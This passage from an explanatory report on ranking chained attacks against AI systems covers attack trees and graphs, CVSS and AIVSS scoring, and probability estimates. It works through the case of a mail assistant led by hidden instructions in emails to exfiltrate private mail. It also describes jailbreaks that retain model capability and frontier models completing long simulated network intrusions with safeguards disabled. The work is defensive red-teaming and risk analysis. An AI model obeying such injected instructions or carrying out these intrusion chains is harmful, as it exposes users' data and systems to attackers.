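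In 2002, Sheyner and colleagues generated attack graphs automatically with a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach and reports those that violate a stated requirement. Each node in their graphs was a state of the whole system. This is very general, but thirty facts that can each be true or false already allow more than a billion states. MulVAL, which Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel published in 2005, avoids most of that growth by giving each fact its own node. It automates the matching procedure by applying rules of the form "if these facts hold, this one follows" to a formal description of a network and its known vulnerabilities.

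ATAG, a framework from 2025, extends MulVAL to AI agents. An agent needs rules that an ordinary network doesn't. For the mail assistant, two of them could be

$$\text{sends mail} \land \text{model obeys hidden text} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{assistant follows attacker},$$

$$\text{uses private mail} \land \text{has data sent outside} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{mail stolen}.$$

Giving each fact one node works if the attacker never loses anything already gained. This assumption is often a fair simplification for a network, but it is doubtful for an agent. A hidden instruction normally disappears when the session ends. In Meta's example, an agent gives up outside communication before it opens internal systems, so the attacker never has private data and a way to send it out at the same time. A graph that only accumulates facts would include both and show a theft that can't happen. A team can prevent this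 by making the facts more specific, such as "can send data out while the hostile text is in context", but then it has many more facts to track.

### Scoring a healthcare assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi's *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) is probably the most detailed application of attack trees to a language-model system so far. They modelled a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, looks things up in electronic health records, and uses outside tools such as translators and medical knowledge bases. An orchestrator plans the tasks and passes information between the model and the tools. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew one tree for each of three harms: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and cutting off access to those records.

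The method is meant for early design, when developers know the parts and their connections but have no findings yet. The researchers therefore didn't attack a running system, but took the leaves from a catalogue of threats they had compiled from ATLAS, OWASP's list and conventional security.

Each path through a tree has three layers. The preconditions are what must already have gone wrong, such as the theft of a clinician's password. The execution is the attack they make possible, such as prompt injection. The impact is the harm at the root. An ordered AND connects the preconditions to the execution because the attacker needs access before carrying out the attack.

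To score the leaves, Nagaraja and Bahsi used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), with which security teams rate software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS has some official guidance on chains, but they wrote their own rules for trees. For each leaf, they looked for a published flaw in other software that works in a similar way, and borrowed its exploitability score:

$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI.$$

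The four factors measure how easy the flaw is to exploit:

- $AV$ (attack vector) is how close the attacker must get. It is 0.85 for an attack over a network and lower for one that needs local or physical access.
- $AC$ (attack complexity) is 0.77 if the attack is straightforward and 0.44 if it needs special circumstances.
- $PR$ (privileges required) is 0.85 for none, 0.62 for an ordinary account and 0.27 for an administrator's.
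- $UI$ (user interaction) is 0.85 if nobody else has to do anything and 0.62 if someone does.

A leaf can score at most $8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 3.89$, the score for the easiest possible attack. When several published flaws matched a leaf, the researchers used the most exploitable one. When none did, they adapted the ratings of a flaw they considered similar.

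The scores then move up the tree:

$$E(\text{OR}) = \max_i E_i, \qquad E(\text{AND}) = \min_i E_i, \qquad E_{\text{path}} = \min\big(E(P),\, E(V^{*})\big).$$

An attacker will choose the easiest alternative, so an OR node gets the highest score among its branches. An AND node is as hard as its hardest requirement, so it gets the lowest score. In the formula for a path, $P$ is the set of alternative preconditions and $V$ is the execution step. The asterisk means that Nagaraja and Bahsi replaced the complexity rating of $V$ with the rating that most of its preconditions have, counting a tie as high. They reason that an attacker who got in by a fragile route has less favourable conditions for the next step.

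Impact enters only at the root. A stolen password is equally hard to get whether the thief wants to leak records or change a treatment, so its score is the same in both trees. The final severity is

$$\text{Severity} = \min\big(6.42 \times [\,1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\,] + E_{\text{path}},\; 10\big),$$

rounded up to one decimal place. $C$, $I$ and $A$ stand for losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each of the three harms has the value 0.56 for one of these and zero for the others, so the impact part is always 3.60.

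For prompt injection that interferes with medical procedures, Nagaraja and Bahsi list five ways to gain control of what reaches the model: hijacking a user's account (2.84), compromising a user's device (3.89), being a malicious user with a valid account (2.84), stealing an access key (2.07) and intercepting the connection (2.22). This is an OR node, so it takes the highest score, 3.89. Four of the five ways are straightforward, so the injection also counts as straightforward and scores 3.89. The lower of these two scores is therefore 3.89, and adding 3.60 and rounding up gives 7.5, which CVSS classes as high.

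### Which paths dominated

Of the 15 main branches in the three trees, 13 tied with a score of 7.5. The exceptions were intercepting web sessions in the first tree (5.9) and flooding the model with prompts in the third (6.5). All 13 tied branches had the maximum exploitability of 3.89. The scoring makes this likely, because one very easy leaf is enough to raise a whole OR node to the maximum.

Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge the clustering and attribute it to their choice of network-reachable systems and harms with equally high impact. They say that equal scores don't mean equal risks and that the tree shows where the effort lies within each path. That is fair, but it also means the scores can't support their conclusion about "a small number of dominant paths". The structure of the trees supports it better. All seven branches of the third tree share five preconditions, including weak authentication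 and no limit on the number of requests, and prompt injection appears in all three trees.

The rule about complexity is harder to defend because finding another way to attack a system can lower its severity score. Suppose a system has one easy way in, with a path score of 3.89 and a severity of 7.5. The team then finds a second way in that is much harder. One precondition is now straightforward and one complex, and the rule counts a tie as complex, so the score for the execution step falls to 2.22 and the severity drops to 5.9. But an attacker would ignore the harder route. Nagaraja and Bahsi call the treatment of ties conservative, but it lowers the estimated risk.

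### Comparing defences

In this scheme, a defence changes one or more of the four factors at a leaf. Multi-factor authentication, for example, makes hijacking an account about as demanding as getting an administrator's privileges, which lowers that leaf from 2.84 to 1.23. Monitoring, logging and regular replacement of keys leave the scores unchanged, because they help the defender respond to an attack without making a single successful attempt any harder. Each defence also has a cost level from 1 to 4, based on engineering work, infrastructure, running effort and inconvenience to users. For the prompt-injection path, the results were:

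| Defences | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Severity | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | None |
| Protect users' devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Put guardrails on prompts | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all preconditions and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

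Protecting devices removes the easiest way in, but two other ways still score 2.84, so the path becomes only a little harder. Guardrails make it harder than device protection does, without changing the preconditions. Human approval of important actions is the most expensive measure, at level 4, and makes no difference to the score once all the preconditions are hard, because the path takes the lower of the two values. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this result useful because it can help a developer avoid paying twice for the same reduction, though they would still keep human approval as a last resort.

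They made the same comparison for attacks on the orchestrator. Hardening its main preconditions lowered the path's score from 3.89 to 2.84, and hardening all of them lowered it to 1.62. Restricting which tasks the orchestrator may run and in what order also lowered it to 1.62, without hardening any preconditions. Combining the restrictions with full hardening lowered it no further.

The cost column gives the range of levels among the individual controls, not their total. Hardening all five preconditions (2–3) therefore looks no more expensive than protecting devices (3), although it includes device protection and five other controls. One of those five, short-lived login sessions, could be dropped without changing the path score. The three guardrails are also grouped together, though each seems to count as making the attack complex. If so, the cheapest one, separating instructions from data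 (cost level 1), would lower the path score to 2.22 by itself.

The lower score follows from assuming that the guardrail makes injection difficult. The study doesn't test that assumption, and the record of published defences against adaptive attacks gives little reason to trust it.

The tree also seems to omit the route of an outsider who hides instructions in a web page that the assistant consults. As scored, an attacker can inject a prompt only after hijacking an account or device, misusing a valid account, stealing a key or intercepting the connection, and this outsider needs none of these. Nagaraja and Bahsi include poisoned knowledge bases, but as an execution step after one of the five preconditions. Hardening all five would lower the severity from 7.5 to 5.3, yet this outsider could attack about as easily as before.

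### MATRA and OpenClaw

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic of maximum and minimum to a particular deployment, with coarser ratings. The system's owner first rates how bad it would be to lose each asset. For the worst harms, the team draws a tree with four levels: the harm, the objectives the attacker must achieve, the techniques for each objective, and the vectors, or concrete routes available in this system. Each vector's likelihood depends on whether the attacker has the necessary skill and how well the existing controls would hold. An objective is as likely as its most likely vector. The harm is as likely as its least likely objective, and its risk is that likelihood times its impact.

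In their example, a developer runs a booking service and uses the OpenClaw agent to handle customer support mail. A malicious customer who wants other customers' records has to manipulate the agent and get the data out, and the team rates both objectives as highly likely. The impact is also high, so the risk is 9, the top of the scale.

The developer could run the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access. This closes one way out, but the risk stays at 9 because the agent's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox, and the agent's chat replies can contain a link that the chat program loads automatically. The risk falls to 3 only when the developer also restricts outgoing mail to approved recipients and removes such links from the replies. The ways out are alternatives, so leaving any one open would apparently keep the score at 9. Manipulating the agent remains highly likely even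 with all three measures, because the agent is supposed to read customers' mail.

In another scenario, which involves no attacker, the developer makes a routine request and the agent writes a faulty database command that corrupts customers' bookings. Giving the agent read-only access makes this impossible, but the risk score falls only from 6 to 3. That seems to be the lowest score a high-impact harm can get on this scale, so such a harm gets the same score whether a defence rules it out or only makes it unlikely.

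The likelihoods are expert judgments. Van hamme and colleagues suggest that red-team results could improve them. Records like the mail assistant's would be useful for this because they include success rates and trial counts.

### Building the maps automatically

Drawing these maps by hand takes time and expertise, and MulVAL needs someone to write its rules beforehand, which *GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes as a bottleneck. Language models can draft a map from source code or incident reports in minutes. Two studies have measured the quality of these drafts. Both used models from 2025, which newer ones may well surpass.

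*THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon Web Services that reads an application's code, identifies threats and draws an attack tree for each. It also labels the steps with techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks, and suggests mitigations. In a test on seven sample applications, the system produced an average of about 240 attack steps per application. Three language models scored the output, and a fourth could confirm or lower their scores. The trees averaged 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is acceptable and 0.75 is good.

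The labels were much worse, with raters finding only 29% of them defensible on average. The system chose each label by comparing the wording of a step with ATT&CK's technique descriptions. When one model instead produced everything in a single call, 63% of its labels were defensible, and the trees scored 0.59. The single call cost $1.33 per application instead of $7.78, but it produced only 87 steps on average. The same model family did both the labelling and the rating in that comparison, which may have helped the single call. A team that links findings by matching their labels should still be wary of the 29% result, since wrong labels create false links and hide real ones.

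ThreatForest also draws each tree separately. If one stolen role lets an attacker both copy data and gain further privileges, the role appears in two trees as if it were two problems. Leo and colleagues chose this design for speed and leave comparison between threats to a later step. This is a serious drawback for grouping findings, because conditions shared by several harms are among the main things a map should show.

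GARAGE concerns vehicles, not AI systems, but its results can be compared with known attacks. Pi and colleagues used four documented hacks, of a Jeep, a Mercedes-Benz, a Nissan and a BMW. They removed each car's own reports from the system's database, hid its make and model, and asked eight language models to work out how an attacker could get from the outside to the car's controls. Each language model made ten attempts per car, producing 320 graphs in total.

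Only 178 of them (55.6%) were logically complete, and 76.9% contained at least one invented element, such as a vulnerability number or protocol that doesn't exist. That rate ranged from 52.5% for the best model to 95% for the worst. The models covered the attacker's way in 95% of the time and the effect on the vehicle 99% of the time, but they often missed some steps in between. They covered the execution of the attacker's code only 15% of the time and the channel for controlling it 33%. A graph with a plausible beginning and end can therefore look finished even when steps in the middle are missing.

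The database made almost no difference. Graphs scored 46.6 out of 100 for feasibility with it and 47.8 without it, so the models were probably relying on what they had learned in training. They may have recognised some of the hacks even though the names were hidden, but the Jeep hack, perhaps the most famous of the four, got the lowest scores. The judge was one of the eight models tested, though two other models agreed fairly well with its rankings on two of the cars.

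A red team could use such a system to suggest links, as long as people check them. Reviewers should focus on the middle of each path, where an invented step is hardest to notice and the path is most likely to depend on it.

### Limits of the maps

An attack tree may miss routes that exist. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that a tree is only as complete as its analyst's knowledge and the catalogues consulted. A tree covering only Cline's sorting agent, for example, would have left out the shared cache. Trees do make gaps easier to repair, because an analyst who learns of a new technique can see which objectives it serves and update only those parts of the tree.

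Eze and colleagues note that attack graphs can grow exponentially with the size of the system. They cite work by Mell and Harang in which different ways of drawing a graph differed in size by orders of magnitude. They also cite Viticchié and colleagues, who removed 81% to 98% of the nodes from graphs of industrial systems as redundant while keeping the critical paths. Eze and colleagues themselves discard places an intruder couldn't have had time to reach since the last sighting. For AI findings, merging duplicates is probably the best place to start.

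A more basic problem is that classical attack graphs ignore probability, so a step either works or it doesn't. In F1, the assistant obeys a hidden instruction in 20% of trials, but a graph that marks F1 as possible treats it the same as an attack that works once in ten thousand tries. Taking the minimum along a path, as the healthcare study and MATRA do, keeps some of this information but ignores the number of steps. Five steps that each work half the time would rate the same as one such step, although all five would succeed only about 3% of the time if they are independent. Taking the maximum at an OR node likewise ignores that an attacker can try several routes. Van hamme and colleagues concede that their rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths interact.

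ThreatForest calculates a probability for each node, but it derives the starting values from features such as a step's depth in the tree and how closely its wording matches a known technique. It also sets every precondition to 100%. Measured rates would be better, provided they come from trials that match the chain's conditions. F4's 50% applies after the assistant has accepted an instruction, as a chain requires. But if the testers typed those instructions themselves, the rate may differ when the instruction arrives in a stranger's mail.

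The maps also contain paths that nobody has demonstrated. GARAGE's graphs are plausible scenarios, not confirmed attacks, and neither the healthcare study nor the OpenClaw case involved carrying out the mapped attacks. A team can mark the difference by drawing a solid line where someone has shown that one step leads to the next, and a dashed line where the link comes only from matching records. On the mail assistant's map, the lines from F1 to F3 and F4 would be dashed, because the testers measured all three separately.

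## Scoring a combination and ranking it against others

The mail assistant's map shows that an outsider could steal private mail, but not how urgent that is compared with everything else on the map. To judge that, the company needs to score the combination as a whole, but most scoring systems in common use rate one vulnerability at a time.

### Chains in CVSS

CVSS, the scale from 0 to 10 that the healthcare study borrowed, has some guidance on chains in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023). FIRST, the non-profit that maintains the system, doesn't make chaining a formal part of the score. But when an attacker can use one vulnerability only after exploiting another, it lets an analyst rate the two together, and asks the analyst to list the separate vulnerabilities and their scores next to the combined one. Its example looks like this:

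| | Vulnerability A | Vulnerability B | Chain: B, then A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker must be | On the machine | Anywhere on the network | Anywhere on the network |
| Account needed | An ordinary one | None | None |
| Must a user do something? | No | Yes, a little | Yes, a little |
| Damage | High | Low | High |

B lets a remote attacker run code as a local user, which is what A requires. The chain therefore has B's ease of attack and A's impact.

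FIRST describes this as combining the "least-restrictive" ratings for ease with the most serious ratings for impact. An analyst who applied that line by line would get the third row wrong. A needs no help from a user, so the least restrictive value would be "no", but the attacker can't reach A without B, and B needs a user. The example avoids this error by using all of B's ratings for ease. This works only because A is easy for anyone who is already on the machine. If A needed rare circumstances, so would the chain, and B's ratings would make the chain look too easy. The healthcare study avoided this problem by giving a path the score of its hardest step.

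An analyst scoring the theft of mail would base its ease on F1, since anyone can send the employee an email, and its impact on F3 and F4. Scored alone, F1 would get a low impact because FIRST tells analysts to count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can reach. For instance, a flaw that reveals an administrator's password counts only as a disclosed secret unless the analyst knows that the attacker has somewhere to log in. This rule is sensible for single flaws, because without it each analyst would assume a different worst case. But it means the theft is counted only when an analyst scores the whole chain.

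FIRST also warns that the base score, usually the only one that vendors and public databases provide, measures severity, not risk. Users are supposed to factor in whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and how much the affected system matters to its owner, since the base score includes neither.

### What the other systems add

Three other systems help with that. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also run by FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability in the next 30 days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds a flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities only if there is reliable evidence that someone has already used it. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. In CISA's version, the analyst answers questions about whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they could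 automate the attack, how much control it gives them and how much the affected service matters. The answers lead to one of four decisions, from monitoring the flaw to fixing it as soon as possible.

EPSS, CISA's list of flaws used in real attacks, and SSVC all deal with one vulnerability at a time. CISA's list reflects chains indirectly, since it may include a modest flaw because attackers use it as one step in a chain, but it doesn't give the other steps. EPSS and CISA's list also cover only flaws with an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. EchoLeak has an entry, but F1 to F5 are findings about one company's own assistant and wouldn't have one. SSVC is the easiest of the three to adapt, since a team can ask the same questions about a combination.

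OWASP has a scoring system for AI agents, called AIVSS. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). It starts from a flaw's CVSS score and adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left[\,C + (10 - C) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\,\right] \times M.$$

Here $C$ is the CVSS score. $F$ is the sum of ten ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1 for properties of the agent such as autonomy, access to tools and memory. $T$ depends on how mature the attack is, from 0.5 for a theoretical flaw to 1 for one that attackers are using, with 0.97 as the default. $M$ is 1 if there are no good mitigations and 0.67 if there are strong ones.

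Suppose the mail assistant's ten ratings add up to 4.5, and that F1 has a CVSS score of 5 and rudeness (F5) a score of 2. With the default values, F1 rises to 7.2 and F5 to 5.5. The lower score gains more because it starts further from the maximum, so the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.7. For findings about the same agent, with the same $F$, $T$ and $M$, the formula can only push the scores closer together and can't change their order.

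OWASP justifies the extra points with an example in which a database flaw becomes catastrophic because the agent can also read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor. The harm in this example comes from a combination, but the formula adds up the agent's properties with equal weight, whether or not the harm depends on them. If removing the sending tool lowered $F$ from 4.5 to 3, the score for F1 would drop only from 7.2 to 6.5, even though this theft would have become impossible. The new score may be reasonable for F1, which is still present, but the formula doesn't score the theft itself.

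OWASP warns users not to average these scores, because the difference between 5 and 6 doesn't mean the same as the difference between 9 and 10. It also advises ignoring differences within a severity band but acting on differences between bands. A team would then treat 7.2 and 8.9 as equal because both are high, but treat 6.8 and 7.2 as different. The warning against averaging is right, but it also casts doubt on a formula that adds and multiplies CVSS scores as if their steps were equal. OWASP is working on an SSVC-style decision tree for agents to go with the scores.

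Critics doubt that CVSS can separate attacks on language models. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), Bahar and Wazan scored 56 published attacks with CVSS and several similar systems and found that the scores varied very little. They blame factors that allow only a few fixed values, because most of the attacks receive the same ones. Part of the similarity may come from their method, since each score was the average of ratings by three language models, and averaging smooths out differences.

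Whole attack paths differ more than the techniques in them. Two prompt injections may get the same CVSS score even though one leads to a mailbox and the other to a chatbot with no tools. A score has to preserve that difference, but in the healthcare study, 13 of 15 branches tied at 7.5.

### The probability of the theft

Probabilities preserve more of it. They also have the advantage that a team can check them against trials. If the attacker tries both F1 (20%) and F2 (10%) and they work independently, at least one hidden instruction gets through 28% of the time. The assistant then sends data out in half of those cases (F4), and its access to the mailbox (F3) is certain, so the theft succeeds with probability

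$$(1 - 0.8 \times 0.9) \times 0.5 = 14\%.$$

It is tempting to calculate the two minimal combinations separately and then merge them. The mail route succeeds 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the time and the document route 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5%. This is wrong because both paths go through F4. If the assistant won't send data out on this occasion, both fail together, whereas the calculation gives the second path a fresh chance. (It would be correct only if the assistant decided about sending separately for each instruction.)

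An error of half a percentage point hardly matters, but the error grows with the number of routes. With ten routes that each work 20% of the time, the correct figure is about 45%. The shortcut gives 65%, which is impossible because F4 lets attacks through at most half the time.

The two routes may not be independent either. If the document worked only when the email would have worked too, the theft would succeed 10% of the time. If the two never worked on the same occasion, it would succeed 15% of the time. So dependence between the routes can't make the figure of 14% far wrong.

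The small number of trials is a bigger problem. Based on the recorded trials of F1, F2 and F4, the 95% interval for the probability of the theft is roughly 8% to 22%. The interval is wide mostly because F4 was tried only 20 times.

### Repeated attempts

An outsider can send more than one email. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or about 78%. Applying the same calculation to the interval for a single attempt gives a range of about 57% to 92% for ten.

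Treating the attempts as independent is a strong assumption. Suppose that half the employees use a setting that makes the theft impossible, and that it works 28% of the time on the rest. The average is still 14%, but ten attempts on one randomly chosen employee now have only about a 48% chance of succeeding at least once, because every attempt on a protected employee fails. An attacker who spreads the ten emails over ten randomly chosen employees still has a 78% chance. A patient attacker may also learn from failures, which would raise the chance of success.

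Detection lowers the chance that repeated attempts will succeed. If each failed attempt has a 20% chance of getting the attacker permanently blocked, ten attempts succeed about 44% of the time, and unlimited attempts only 45%. A ranking based on repeated attempts should therefore state the number of attempts and what happens after a failure.

### Defences that fail together

Dependence made little difference to the two routes, but it can make an enormous difference to two layers of defence. Suppose the company puts two filters in front of the assistant and each misses 10% of hidden instructions. If they miss independently, both miss only 1%. If they miss exactly the same instructions, both miss 10%, and the second filter is useless. With a correlation $r$ between the misses, the joint rate is

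$$0.1^2 + r \times 0.1 \times 0.9,$$

which runs from 1% at $r = 0$ to 10% at $r = 1$. (It could fall below 1% if one filter were especially good at what the other misses.)

If an attacker has two routes and needs only one to work, the chance of success is between the better route's success rate and the sum of both rates. But if the attacker must get past two filters, the chance that both fail can be as high as one filter's miss rate, or as low as the product of the two miss rates or lower. With three filters that each miss 10% of attacks, the range widens, from 0.1% if they fail independently to 10% if they all miss the same attacks.

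It is safer to assume that the filters' misses are positively correlated, because filters often have similar training data and tend to miss the same innocent-looking instructions. None of the pairs of safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed studied clearly differed from a correlation of 0.62. At that correlation, the two filters would jointly miss about 6.6% of instructions, so the second would stop only about a third of what got past the first. A team that multiplied the miss rates would expect 1% and rank the combination much too low.

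### Impact and effort

Severity also depends on what a success costs the company and the attacker. In the invented example, suppose a theft of mail costs the company $100,000 and a rude reply costs it $500. The expected loss is then $14,000 for each attempted theft and $150 for each provocation. The theft would still rank first if the company had overestimated its cost tenfold.

Frequency can reverse this order. If outsiders attempt ten thefts a year and staff provoke the assistant 1,000 times, the expected yearly losses are $140,000 from theft and $150,000 from rudeness. A red team can't measure how often real attackers will try, which is why a system like EPSS is useful where it applies. A company may also reasonably care more about one large loss than about many small ones that add up to the same amount.

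An attacker's average cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. At a 14% success rate, the theft takes about seven emails on average, which cost almost nothing to send. Other attacks need a stolen password, rare skills or weeks of work. A ranking should record these requirements separately, because a criminal gang and a bored employee have different resources.

### How much ability a jailbreak leaves

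Some attackers want to use the model's own skill, such as its knowledge of biology. A jailbreak that gets a reply is less useful to them if it also makes the model worse at the task. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax, and it might make elaborate combinations less dangerous than one would expect from their success rates.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. The jailbreaks ranged from single tricks to combinations of several, and most came from experienced testers. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five tests, mainly in biology. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, lost 7.7% when it could think at length before answering.

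A larger model can often decode a disguised question that a smaller one can't. Bullwinkel and colleagues, drawing on their work at Microsoft, consider it a waste of effort to test advanced encodings on a model too weak to decode them. A jailbreak that deserves a low rank against one model can therefore deserve a high rank against its successor.

The more text a jailbreak added to the prompt, the more accuracy the models tended to lose (a rank correlation of 0.69). They also lost more on reasoning tasks than on factual recall. But an attacker can choose a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less than average, and the strongest attack in the study reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a frontier model is safe.

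The study probably understates the loss in some respects. For each jailbreak and test, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best, which a real attacker would first have to find. Multiple-choice questions also reward guessing. If a jailbreak lowers accuracy from 80% to 60% on four-option questions, the model loses a quarter of its score, but more than a third of the points it scored above the 25% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested only Claude models.

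Losses in performance may also build up over a long task. If a model became 7.7% less likely to get each of ten steps right, and the steps were independent, its chance of completing all ten would fall by more than half. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. A team that ranks jailbreaks should therefore measure the model's remaining performance on the task that matters rather than rely on a figure from a quiz.

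### Long chains

If every step of a 32-step attack works 90% of the time and the attacker gets one try at each, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. At 50% per step, it practically never succeeds. Someone relying on this arithmetic might rank long chains last. The rule of thumb Ofcom heard about, which discounts attacks that take more than 20 exchanges, has the same effect.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested an attack of this length. Its cyber range The Last Ones, a simulated network for practising attacks, has about 20 machines on four subnets. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take it over in 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on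 average. The next best model averaged 16.

Results have since improved. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, since 3 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range that no model had completed before.

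The arithmetic is wrong because it assumes the attacker gets only one try per step. A step that works half the time works at least once in five tries about 97% of the time, and 32 such steps in a row then succeed about 36% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, but an agent that can notice a failure and try something else will often get much further than you would expect from single-try rates. Retrying was also easy on this network because it had no active defenders and the models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alert.

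AISI's more recent range, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route through it, whereas The Last Ones contains a prepared chain of weaknesses. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Even 12 of 12 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%, which is still very high for such a task.

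Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra. A firm that discounts long attacks because they take too much patience should reconsider, at least if its likely attackers could get a model like these without its safeguards.

That condition matters because AISI switched the safeguards off for the test. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services from the start, though without login details, so we can learn little from the runs about how well the models break in from outside. Automatic protection was running on the machines, but no security team was watching, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK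 Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. The length of a chain is now weak evidence that it is harmless, but active monitoring along the way could still be good evidence if someone has tested the monitoring.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that basic techniques often work as well as, and sometimes better than, attacks that compute a model's gradients, the mathematical signals used to train it. They cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 web pages that may have been designed to fool a phishing detector. The attackers had mostly used simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo.

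A simple attack can still have many steps. In one operation, Microsoft's red team chained several hand-written attacks to steal private user data, and the team recommends both using simple techniques and attacking the whole system. When a short attack leads to the same harm as a long one, an attacker has little reason to use the long one, so the short one should determine the rank. The long one should still be recorded, because it may be the only one that works after the company fixes the short one.

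### A ranking rule

A team can put all this together without inventing another score:

1. For each harm, state who the attacker is and how many attempts they get. Put all the minimal combinations that lead to that harm under one entry.
2. Call the entry demonstrated if someone has carried out at least one of its combinations from beginning to end on this system. Otherwise call it hypothetical and note which links nobody has tested.
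3. Keep demonstrated and hypothetical entries in separate lists, and sort each list by impact, using a few broad bands with written definitions.
4. Within a band, compare the intervals for the probability of success, not the single best estimates. Place one entry above another only if its whole interval is higher. Otherwise treat them as tied, and look first at the one that costs the attacker less.

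Ties can overlap. If three entries have intervals of 25–50%, 20–35% and 8–22%, the first is clearly above the third, but the second ties with both. The team can then report each entry's place as a range, here 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3. Treating overlapping intervals as ties is cautious, because two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little, but it keeps the list from changing order every time someone runs another ten trials.

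For one attempt each, the mail assistant's entries would look like this:

| Harm | Conditions | Status | Impact | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private mail stolen | F1 or F2, with F3 and F4 | Hypothetical: nobody has run the steps together | High | 14% (8–22%) |
| Fraudulent messages sent in the employee's name | F1 or F2, with F4 | Hypothetical: testers measured F4 only for sending data | High | 14% (8–22%) |
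| Rude reply | F5 | Demonstrated | Low | 30% (22–40%) |

The fraud gets the same figure as the theft because F3 always works, so leaving F3 out doesn't change the result. Rudeness ranks first on the demonstrated list because it is the only entry. A hypothetical entry can be at least as urgent as a demonstrated one, so a manager should read both lists from the top.

The intervals for the two hypothetical entries are too narrow because they cover only chance variation in the trials. They depend on the assumption that the assistant sends data out as readily for a stranger's hidden instruction as it did in the tests of F4. If that assumption is wrong, the true probability of theft could be anywhere from zero to about 28%, the rate at which the assistant accepts an instruction, or a little higher because that rate is also uncertain.

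The status should include a date and the model version, because an update can change the result in either direction. One success is enough to mark an entry as demonstrated, but it is weak evidence of the rate. If the company ran the whole theft 100 times and it worked 14 times, the interval would be about 9% to 22%. That is hardly narrower than the company's current interval, but it would not depend on an untested link.

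## Choosing which combinations to test next

Two of the three entries on the mail assistant's ranked list are hypothetical, so the company could run both attacks from beginning to end. A team with more techniques to combine has to choose which combinations to test. Running all 132 ordered pairs from the study by Bugnot and colleagues on its 520 prompts and three models takes 132 × 520 × 3 = 205,920 tests. The same 12 techniques form 1,320 ordered triples, which would take 2,059,200 tests. Chains of four would take about 18.5 million.

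### How many factors a failure involves

Software testers have the same problem, because a program with many settings has more combinations than anyone can run. Between 1999 and 2004, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined known software failures and counted how many factors had to take particular values at once to trigger each one. A factor is anything a tester can vary, such as a setting or an input. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* gives the cumulative shares for six kinds of software:

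| Factors involved | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security | Aircraft collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% | Not reported |
| Up to 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% | 53% |
| Up to 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% | 74% |
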